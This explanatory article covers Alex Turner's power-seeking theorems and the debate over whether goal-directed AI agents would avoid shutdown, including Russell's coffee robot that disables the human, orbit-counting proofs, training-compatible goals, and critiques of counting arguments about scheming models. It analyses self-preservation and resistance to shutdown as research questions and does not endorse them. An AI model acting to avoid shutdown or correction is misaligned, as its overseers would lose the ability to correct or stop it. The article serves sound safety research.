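# Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems and what they imply about AI systems avoiding shutdown

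## The shutdown question and how Turner measures power

Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about goal-directed agents in environments where shutdown is a possible outcome. Turner and several co-authors proved them between 2019 and 2022, and offered the first of them to clarify a long-running dispute over whether highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power and resist being switched off. Roughly, the theorems show that in many such environments, for most goals an agent might have, it does better by staying switched on than by accepting shutdown. They concern idealised models of decision-making, and Turner later rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies the goal of a trained AI system.

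### The dispute over instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so if it rates outcomes by how much chess it gets to play, it will rate shutdown very low and act to prevent it. The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and some ability to foresee how shutdown would affect that goal, not that it fears death.

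The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He includes self-preservation among these aims if the agent's goal extends some way into the future, because only then does it matter whether the agent is still around to work on it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named the property that such an agent would lack. An AI system is corrigible in that paper's sense if, among other things, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. Turner uses the word in nearly the same sense, for an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate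 them.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, disagreed in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article for Scientific American. They argued that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. On this view, people fear that machines will seek power because they wrongly expect them to behave like primates.

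Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied online, in an exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He described a model environment in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent any instincts. Zador doubted that this plan would be optimal in a realistic environment, since people would retaliate. LeCun pointed out that the agent would have no motive to press the button once the coffee arrived, and said that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Russell answered that companies had already given powerful systems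 the wrong objective, and cited Facebook's former practice of maximising clicks.

Russell's example refutes the argument from evolution, because the robot protects itself without any evolved instinct. But the example covers only one goal in one environment, which Russell chose to make his point. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee is also correct, and it agrees with Bostrom's condition that the goal must concern the future. Neither side could say for what share of goals, and in what kinds of environment, avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve its goal.

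Turner was then a graduate student at Oregon State University, where Prasad Tadepalli advised him. He explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he came to the question through his work on side effects. He had devised a method for limiting an agent's side effects by penalising it for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals. The penalty worked in small test environments, where it discouraged an agent, for instance, from shoving a box irretrievably into a corner. But Turner had no formal explanation for why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about, and he wrote his paper on power to find out what in the structure of the world makes this happen.

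Turner, Smith and colleagues released the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2019 and presented a much revised one at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. In 2020, Turner published an essay on non-obstruction, his account of why people want AI systems that accept correction. At NeurIPS 2022, he and Tadepalli extended the theorems to a wider class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which need not be optimal.

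### The candy game

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an environment as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Turner likes to illustrate the theory with a game that has five states. At the start, the agent can take candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug from a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, which means an agent that enters one stays there forever. Researchers often represent shutdown as a terminal state too.

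A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every time step it spends there. In the 2021 theorems, the reward function represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies also requires a discount rate, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, so at γ = 1/2 a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy earns more total discounted reward.

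Suppose candy is worth 0.6 per step, waiting 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.3. The reward at the start is the same either way, so we can ignore it. At γ = 1/2, taking the candy and staying with it forever adds up to 0.6, while waiting and then having chocolate forever adds up to 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the candy. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.4 for candy and about 7.4 for chocolate, so the optimal policy waits. The goal is the same in both cases, but the optimal policy changes because a higher γ gives future rewards more weight.

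Discounting also qualifies Russell's coffee example. If pressing the button takes no time, the optimal agent presses it however unlikely the human is to interfere. If pressing delays the coffee by one step, and the human would otherwise switch the agent off with probability *p*, then pressing is optimal only when γ exceeds 1 − *p*. An agent with γ = 0.99 would press the button only if the risk of being switched off was above one percent.

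Turner wants to know what happens across many goals, so let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When γ is close to 1, nearly all of the agent's reward comes from the terminal state where it ends up, and the single step spent waiting hardly matters. Each of the three terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent reaches two of them by waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions and candy for 1/3.

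When γ is close to 0, the agent chooses whichever of its two next states has the higher reward, and about half of the reward functions favour waiting. In this game the share that favour waiting is exactly 1/2 + γ/6, so it grows steadily as the agent gives the future more weight. Waiting is favoured more often because it leads to more of the states worth reaching, even though no reward function in the collection rewards the agent for keeping its options open.

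### The definition of POWER

The word "power" has many meanings in philosophy, and Turner and colleagues adopt the one on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most things a person might want to do. Physical restraint takes power away for the same reason. To turn this into a number, they begin with optimal value, the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from a given state under a given reward function. That measures how well the agent can do at one goal. Averaging over many reward functions then measures how well it can do at goals in general. With two corrections, the average becomes the quantity that they write in capitals:

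POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here *s* is the state, R(s) is its reward, V(s, γ) is the optimal value from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't control. Total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it into a weighted average per time step. This keeps POWER between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. POWER at γ = 1 is the limit as γ approaches 1.

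In the candy game, an agent at candy has no choices left and collects the candy reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of candy is 1/2. An agent at wait can still pick the better of chocolate and hug, and the larger of two such random rewards averages 2/3. From the start, at γ = 1, the agent can get the best of all three terminal states, whose reward averages 3/4.

These fractions follow the rule that the best of *n* independent options averages n/(n + 1). If the options are *n* random points on a line from 0 to 1, they cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry every gap has the same average length, 1/(n + 1). The highest point has *n* gaps below it, so its average position is n/(n + 1). Each further option adds less than the one before. Going from one option to two raises the average by 1/6, while going from nine to ten raises it by less than 1/100.

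Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than taking the candy, because it leads to a state with POWER 2/3 rather than 1/2. An optimal agent that waits keeps its options open for one step, then gives them up by taking the chocolate, which puts it in a terminal state with POWER 1/2.

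Two features of the definition limit what we can conclude from a POWER figure alone. First, the figure depends on the distribution of reward functions. If candy is the only state that ever carries reward, then candy has the maximum POWER and wait has none. The 2021 theorems therefore compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself instead of relying on one chosen distribution. Second, the definition assumes an agent that always finds the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which some policy has a player choosing the winning ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win.

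A variant of POWER for agents with ordinary limits replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this variant, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving. Suppose there are five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has POWER 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

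### Why gaining POWER and acting optimally can come apart

In the candy game, waiting leads to more POWER and is also optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix to the 2021 paper (Proposition B.1) that these two properties don't always go together, so "optimal agents tend to seek power" is not true by definition.

Their counterexample gives the agent a choice between going north and going northeast. Rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 1. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going northeast to one with POWER 2/3. By the n/(n + 1) rule, the northern state has three long-run options and the northeastern state has two, both of which are also available from the northern state. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going northeast for 2/3.

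The extra outcome in the north is the best of the three for a third of reward functions, and only those favour going north. For the rest, the best outcome can also be reached through the northeast, and the northern route is a detour. POWER is still higher in the north because it is an average and so reflects how much the agent gains, whereas the share of reward functions that favour an action counts a large gain the same as a tiny one. When the extra outcome is the best, it beats the runner-up by 1/4 on average. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

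So a proof that staying on gives an agent more POWER would not by itself establish that optimal agents stay on. Turner and colleagues prove separate results about POWER and optimality. They also describe a common situation in which both results favor the same action when γ is 1. In this situation, two actions lead to long-run outcomes that do not overlap, and one set of outcomes contains a matching copy of the other plus additional outcomes. The candy game is an example, since an agent that takes the candy can never get to the chocolate or the hug, and an agent that waits can never go back for the candy.

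## Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown: the 2021 theorem and its 2022 extension

The proof that most goals favour avoiding shutdown is a counting argument. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has only three possible endings, or terminal states. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at an apple or a cherry.

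Suppose the agent values one ending at 10, another at 5 and the remaining one at 0. There are six ways to assign these values:

| Ghost (death) | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Two of these goals favour death and four favour survival. The six goals make up an orbit, the set of all goals you can get from one goal by changing which outcomes receive which values. Orbits are smaller when values repeat. For example, the values 10, 0 and 0 give only three goals, one of which favours death.

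Turner and colleagues use "most" in a technical sense. Most reward functions favour option B over option A if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A. This is weaker than the everyday meaning because an even split is enough, so it guarantees only that B is at least as good as A for half or more of each orbit. But it is stricter than a statement about random rewards, such as the two-thirds figure for the candy game, because it has to hold in every orbit, whatever values the rewards take.

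We can prove the result for Pac-Man without listing any goals. If a goal rates the ghost strictly highest, swapping the values of the ghost and the apple produces a goal that rates the apple highest, and so favours survival. Two different goals never turn into the same one, because repeating the swap recovers the original. Every goal that favours death therefore has its own survival-favouring partner in the same orbit, so goals that favour death can't be in the majority. The swap doesn't prove the same about goals that favour survival, because a goal that rates the cherry highest still does so after the swap.

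### The theorem for optimal agents

The general theorem covers everything an agent might do in the long run. It assumes a finite MDP in which the agent can observe the whole state, and an agent that maximises its average reward per time step, as optimal policies do when γ is 1. Rewards received before the agent settles into a long-run pattern don't affect this average. Turner and colleagues describe each pattern by the share of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution (RSD). An agent that stays at the apple forever spends all its time there, while one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. The average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share of the time.

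Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are available from the agent's current state *s*. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′. This means that some way of swapping states in pairs turns every RSD in D′ into one that belongs to D.
- The RSDs in D and D′ share no states with any other RSD that is the unique best choice for some reward function.

Under these conditions,

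P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that some RSD in D maximises average reward, and "≥most" means that the inequality holds for most reward functions in the technical sense. For a single reward function, the probability is simply 1 or 0. If D also contains an RSD outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then the reverse statement is false, so D has a strict majority in at least one orbit.

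The need for a copy shows that the theorem is about control as well as the number of outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man still survives by going right, but a coin toss decides whether he gets the apple or the cherry. Going right is now worth the average of the two. If the three endings are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, four of the six possible goals favour death, but if they are worth 10, 1 and 0, four favour survival. So neither direction is better for most goals, even though two of the three endings are still to the right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees. No measure of power that most goals favour can rank every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. He expects predictions to be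 easier for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The condition about shared states ensures that a swap doesn't improve some third option as well. Suppose Pac-Man could also alternate forever between the apple and a banana, but could not stay at the banana. If the ghost is worth 10, the apple 0 and the banana 12, alternating averages 6, so death, worth 10, is best. If we swap the values of the ghost and the apple, death is worth 0 and staying at the apple is worth 10, but staying is still not optimal because alternating now averages 11.

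Corollary 6.14 avoids this difficulty by comparing one state with everything else. Let *x* be a state where the agent could stay forever. D′ contains only the RSD of staying at *x*, and D contains all the others, so no third option remains. To find a copy, we need just one other state where the agent could stay, and we swap it with *x*. Therefore,

P(all RSDs except staying at *x*, average) ≥most P(staying at *x*, average)

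If the agent could stay in a third state, the reverse statement is false. In the Pac-Man example, *x* is the ghost, and the apple and the cherry are the other two states.

### From the corollary to shutdown

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, not which states it passes through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. For most reward functions, an optimal robot doesn't idle in that spot forever, but it may well cross it on its way somewhere else.

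Shutdown is different if we model it as a terminal state, because a robot that enters it can never leave. By the corollary, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, provided the robot has at least one other place to stay, so they favour never shutting down. Delaying shutdown isn't enough, because even a million steps of useful work beforehand make no difference to the robot's long-run average reward.

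That last point depends on γ being exactly 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave a similar extension of the result about optimal behaviour to future work. Their Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, but it requires the options to match step by step. Even the candy game doesn't meet this requirement, because the candy is available one step sooner than the chocolate.

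The majority can be much larger than the theorem guarantees. Before he developed the argument from orbits, Turner considered a grid of eleven states from the AI textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. One of the states is a trap that the agent can't leave. In the textbook, the agent earns its reward at a different square and avoids the trap, but other reward functions would send it there. Turner calculated how often this happens. With independent random rewards, as in the candy game, and γ close enough to 1, entering the trap is optimal only if it has the highest reward of all eleven states, which has a probability of 1/11. If the trap represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for ten reward functions in eleven, and the proportion grows as we add states where the agent could stay.

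### Decision rules that need not be optimal

In their 2021 paper, Turner and his coauthors asked whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a larger majority than one swap does. Turner and Tadepalli proved a year later that more swaps can. Their proof also applies to many agents that don't choose optimally.

They represent a decision procedure by p(X | θ), the probability that it selects an outcome from the set X when its input is θ. The input can be a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, but it can also be any other setting whose parts we can permute. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit of inputs, we can find *n* permutations with these properties:

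- Each permutation turns every input that makes A more probable than B into one that makes B more probable than A.
- The new inputs are still ones that the procedure can receive.
- Different permutations never produce the same new input.

Theorem 3.6 states that, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many inputs then favour B as favour A. If *k* inputs in an orbit favour A, each of the *n* permutations turns them into *k* different inputs that favour B. These *n* groups don't overlap, so at least *n* × *k* inputs favour B. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2 because we can swap the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's. The two swaps turn the two goals that favour death into four different goals that favour survival. If survival offered 500 copies of the death outcome, the ratio would be at least 500 to 1.

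The proof requires only that a change in the procedure's input can redirect it from A to B, however the procedure reaches its decision. For several decision rules, the table gives the number of the six Pac-Man goals under which survival is more likely than death, equally likely or less likely.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Survival less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
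| Choose the worst ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing, with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose an ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent can choose any ending, with a probability that rises exponentially with the ending's value. At Turner and Tadepalli's setting, it survives with a probability of at least 0.993 under four goals and about 0.007 under the other two. A satisficer picks at random among the endings that meet a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives when the ghost is worth 0, and survives half the time otherwise. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any rule that selects among outcomes using only their expected utilities, if one set of outcomes contains enough copies of another.

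A Pac-Man who picks an ending at random and then navigates to it usually has to stay alive to get there, whereas one who moves at random soon runs into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

The rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the values doesn't affect what it does. The effect of retargetability also depends on what a rule can be redirected towards. Turner and Tadepalli describe a situation in which only one of five actions keeps the agent alive. Most reward functions favour one of the four fatal actions if the agent chooses by immediate reward, but they favour the action that keeps it alive if the agent chooses by final outcomes and survival offers more of them. So retargetability leads to shutdown avoidance only when the agent selects among long-run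 outcomes and knows how to reach them.

### Are all permutations equally likely?

A count of goals gives a probability only if every goal in the orbit is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and later in the paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Practical objectives also tend to be simple, such as points for touchdowns or for solving a Rubik's cube. People are unlikely to specify most permutations of such an objective because, as Turner has pointed out, these give some states high rewards and others low rewards without following a simple rule.

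The theorem applies to any probability distribution over reward functions, including a designer's well-informed beliefs, but it then counts permuted versions of those beliefs. If we know that Pac-Man's goal is one of the two that favour death, we can correctly predict that he will go left. Learning that most permutations of our beliefs would have led to a different prediction doesn't help us.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues say in their paper that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument, which the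 theorem doesn't supply.

In 2021 Turner considered the case where simpler goals are more likely, so that a goal's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. He showed that goals that favour survival then have at least some fixed fraction of the weight of those that favour shutdown. This is because we can turn a program for a goal that favours shutdown into one for a goal that favours survival by adding a few lines of code that swap the values. But the guaranteed fraction could be tiny, only about one in a million if the extra code takes 20 bits. Turner expected the true fraction to be far larger, because many other swaps would also work, but he didn't prove it.

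Tarsney defends equal weighting as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. Used this way, the count seems a reasonable starting point, which we revise when we learn how people designed and trained the system. That information could also strengthen the prediction. For example, Pac-Man's usual score rewards staying alive, and people who build a machine for continuing work will often give it goals that require it to keep running.

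Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), adds that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. But in Turner's model the reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so a goal that rules out robbery is just one more reward function. The example therefore returns us to the question of which reward functions are likely. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer. Arguments for catastrophe depend on agents seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but counting the goals that favour survival ignores how much each goal gains from it.

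### How many outcomes does shutdown have?

The count also depends on how the model divides the world into outcomes. If shutdown is a single state, it will rarely be the best of many. But the world goes on after an AI system shuts down, and the states the world could then be in may differ in value under a given goal. Suppose Pac-Man could die with any of three scores, each counted as a separate ending. Death would then account for three of the five endings, and if all five had different values, dying would be optimal for 3/5 of the arrangements.

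Turner and colleagues divide outcomes in a similar way when they analyse the full game of Pac-Man. Their "game over" state shows the final configuration of the screen, so dying now and dying later are different outcomes. They conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, though these functions may still favour dying later.

Turner has argued that no reasonable model could have most agents agreeing to deactivation, but he assumed that a single state represents deactivation. Theorem 6.13 supports a better argument because it can compare sets of outcomes. Imagine a robot that can leave a room in any of 100 conditions and then either stay on or switch off. We can pair each outcome where the robot is off with the one where it is on and the room is the same. Goals that favour switching off therefore can't be in the majority. But if these 200 outcomes are the only ones, as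 many goals favour switching off as staying on. Most goals favour staying on only if the robot can do something while running that it can't do while off, such as holding a door open.

Goals about whole histories can produce the same kind of tie. A person might care about the order in which a robot cleaned a room, not just whether it is clean now. In an MDP, an agent in a terminal state still has actions, although they have no effect. Suppose Pac-Man chooses left or right three times, and dies if his first choice is left. There are eight sequences, and four start with left. If a goal can give each sequence its own value, including the choices after death, the best sequence starts with left in exactly half of the ways to arrange those values among the sequences.

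Turner granted that goals drawn uniformly from all goals over histories might not lead to instrumental convergence. Such goals are so flexible that any behaviour is optimal for some of them. He replied that the reward functions people use in practice have more structure, because reward usually adds up over time and depends on what the agent observes. He expected a greater proportion of these goals to favour seeking power, and thought the same might be true of the simpler goals over histories. He didn't prove either claim. Both concern which goals are likely, and counting permutations can't establish that.

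## Whether the theorems describe trained models

The theorems assume a goal, or some other input to a decision procedure, and show which option it favours. Developers of modern AI systems train a neural network by adjusting its numerical parameters until it does well on the training tasks. Any goals the network has result from that training, rather than being written in directly. To apply the theorems to a trained model, we need to know how training turns rewards into goals.

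### Retargetable training in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. The process takes a reward function and produces a trained policy, and it is retargetable if permuting the rewards can redirect what the trained policy does. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it seldom awards points.

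Suppose a perfect planner receives reward only for the screen it sees after 1,000 steps, and each possible screen can have its own reward. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because a planner that leaves can see other rooms, carry more combinations of items and reach more scores. Most reward functions therefore lead the planner out of the first room.

Nobody can search every sequence of 1,000 moves, so developers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. What it learns then depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room. It doesn't encounter the rewards beyond that room, so changing them has no effect on what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. The agent earns a fixed, positive amount for each item it holds at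 the end. If it stays in the first room, where it can get only a key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to places it has already found and explores onwards from them, to be even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli reasoned about these algorithms but did not train agents on permuted rewards. The sword example also depends heavily on the assumption that every item has positive value. Under that assumption, an agent that can navigate well could finish with both the key and the sword, which is better than finishing with the key alone, however much each is worth.

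Turner and Tadepalli argue more broadly that developers want algorithms that can learn many different tasks, and that this flexibility is much the same thing as retargetability. In 2022 they wrote that existing agents were harmless because those agents could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They predicted that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. This prediction also depends on an assumption they call speculation, that training gives agents internal goals and that different rewards would give them different goals.

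### Goals that fit the training data

A developer trains a model with one reward function, not an orbit of them. The practical question is what the resulting model will do in situations its training didn't cover. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to answer it by counting the goals an agent might have learned.

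"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training is optimal. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

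Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more states it has never visited. If the agent couldn't have reached any of these states during training, their rewards don't affect which behaviour is optimal in training. We can therefore permute those rewards and get goals that still fit the training data.

Their proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state, which is a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner's examples an agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever. Let V be the number of visits the agent can make to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ. If the agent takes three steps to get there and can then stay, V = γ² / (1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62.

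At γ = 0.7, for example, V is about 1.6. If shutdown is worth 10 and each visit to the recurrent state is worth 3, shutting down earns 10 and the alternative earns about 4.9, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down earns 3 and the alternative earns about 16, so the agent avoids shutdown. The same happens with any goal that favours shutdown, provided V is greater than 1. With *n* such recurrent states there are *n* swaps, so at least *n* training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours accepting it. Raising γ strengthens the result because V then also exceeds 1 for states that are further away or that the agent can visit less often.

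The result assumes that the environment is finite and that rewards aren't negative. Negative rewards can make the agent shut down both before and after the swap. This happens if shutdown has a reward of −1, each visit to the recurrent state has a reward of −3, and V is 10, because after the swap, losing 3 once is still better than losing 1 ten times. The result also assumes that the agent can't get back to any state it knows from training and that the shutdown state is new to it, so the theorem doesn't apply if developers include shutdown in the training.

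Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The random choice is the hardest part to accept, because it lets the rewards of new states vary independently of everything the agent has learned. An agent that has learned to value coins will probably value them in a new level too. In the altered levels, the CoinRun agent followed a simple pattern that had worked before, rather than an arbitrary goal. So the theorem shows that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out shutdown avoidance in unfamiliar situations, but its probabilities are realistic only if models generalise almost at random.

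### Turner's reservations

In an online exchange about the theorems for optimal agents, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because finding one in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power. He suggested that an optimal human would be born knowing vast amounts of useful information, which tells us nothing about how real people behave. He also thought that the goals networks learn might be very unlike reward functions. Training may readily produce agents that follow rules and only rarely agents that plan for outcomes. The rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever seeking power.

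Turner replied that a simplified model is a good place to start, as when physicists treat a cow as a sphere. He argued that people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying on, so a highly intelligent agent, even one that isn't optimal, should see it too. Ngo answered that some simplifications mislead, and that Turner hadn't shown his was useful. Turner makes a good point about agents that already plan towards long-term goals, but he doesn't address whether training produces such agents. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful.

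In 2022 Turner also rejected the idea that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms in which reward controls how strongly each update makes the agent's recent actions more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it needn't want anyone to press it. Turner compared this to evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness without making fitness their goal.

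According to a forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. He would also call an agent reward-driven if most of its ability came from searching ahead for high reward, but he doubts that this describes the most successful systems. In 2025 he added that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training might strengthen their thoughts about reward. He regards this as a question for experiments.

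If Turner is right about reward, permuting a model's training rewards doesn't necessarily permute its goals in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli caution about this in a footnote. The problem is less serious for Krakovna and Kramar, who count all the goals that fit the agent's training and don't assume it learned the training reward itself.

Turner was slow to publicise the 2022 paper because he had come to believe that the usual worries about utility-maximising AI were subtly misguided, and he felt that sharing the result would make matters worse. He still found the mathematics beautiful, and thought that the paper, unlike its predecessor, might apply to realistic agents.

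By 2024 Turner was criticising counting arguments in general. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he discussed the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", models that pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He quoted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the same reasoning to a network that learns four-digit addition from a sample of problems. Nearly all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers to most other problems, so by this reasoning the network should fail on them. But such networks do generalise to new problems, because training favours some functions far more than others.

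This example is also a reason not to choose at random from the training-compatible set, since the functions that fit the addition sample form the same kind of set. Turner included his own theorems among the mistakes, citing both papers and calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on them. Evan Hubinger, who has made counting arguments about scheming, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had been counting parameter settings or programs. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do that.

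The essay covers models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted using human feedback, and excludes systems deliberately trained as agents. When a reader asked about long training in environments that reward outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea because it might well produce agents with broad aims. AI companies now train their leading models to act as agents, so the essay offers much less reassurance about them.

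Turner still thinks the theorems offer some insight into a narrower case, an agent that represents its own goals and uses them to plan. Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of several plans, ranks those outcomes and follows the plan with the best one. Swapping the values it assigns to those outcomes would redirect it, however it came to assign them, so the theorem about retargetability could apply. We would still need to know which rankings training tends to produce.

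Turner's later remarks emphasise this last condition. In online comments, he has said that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for which networks training is likely to produce. In early 2026 he published an essay called *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, using "psychology" to mean how the AI will make decisions. When one reader suggested that most programs capable of building a certain advanced device would also kill humanity, Turner objected that this can't be a fact about the space of programs alone, because it also depends on how people generate the programs.

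Turner still thinks AI is dangerous. At a summit in October 2026, he put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three and called for a slowdown of the largest training runs, as EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026). This view is compatible with rejecting a particular argument for the danger.

### Thorstad and Tarsney on pursuing power

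Thorstad separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He denies that Turner's model supports the second claim.

In his view, shutdown avoidance helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI system that is trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1. And in their sense of power, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. These are good objections to an argument for catastrophe, but they don't affect the theorem about shutdown.

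Thorstad's Dreamland example does challenge that theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give us an easy way to make agents harmless. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines predictions that rely on modelling shutdown as a single state.

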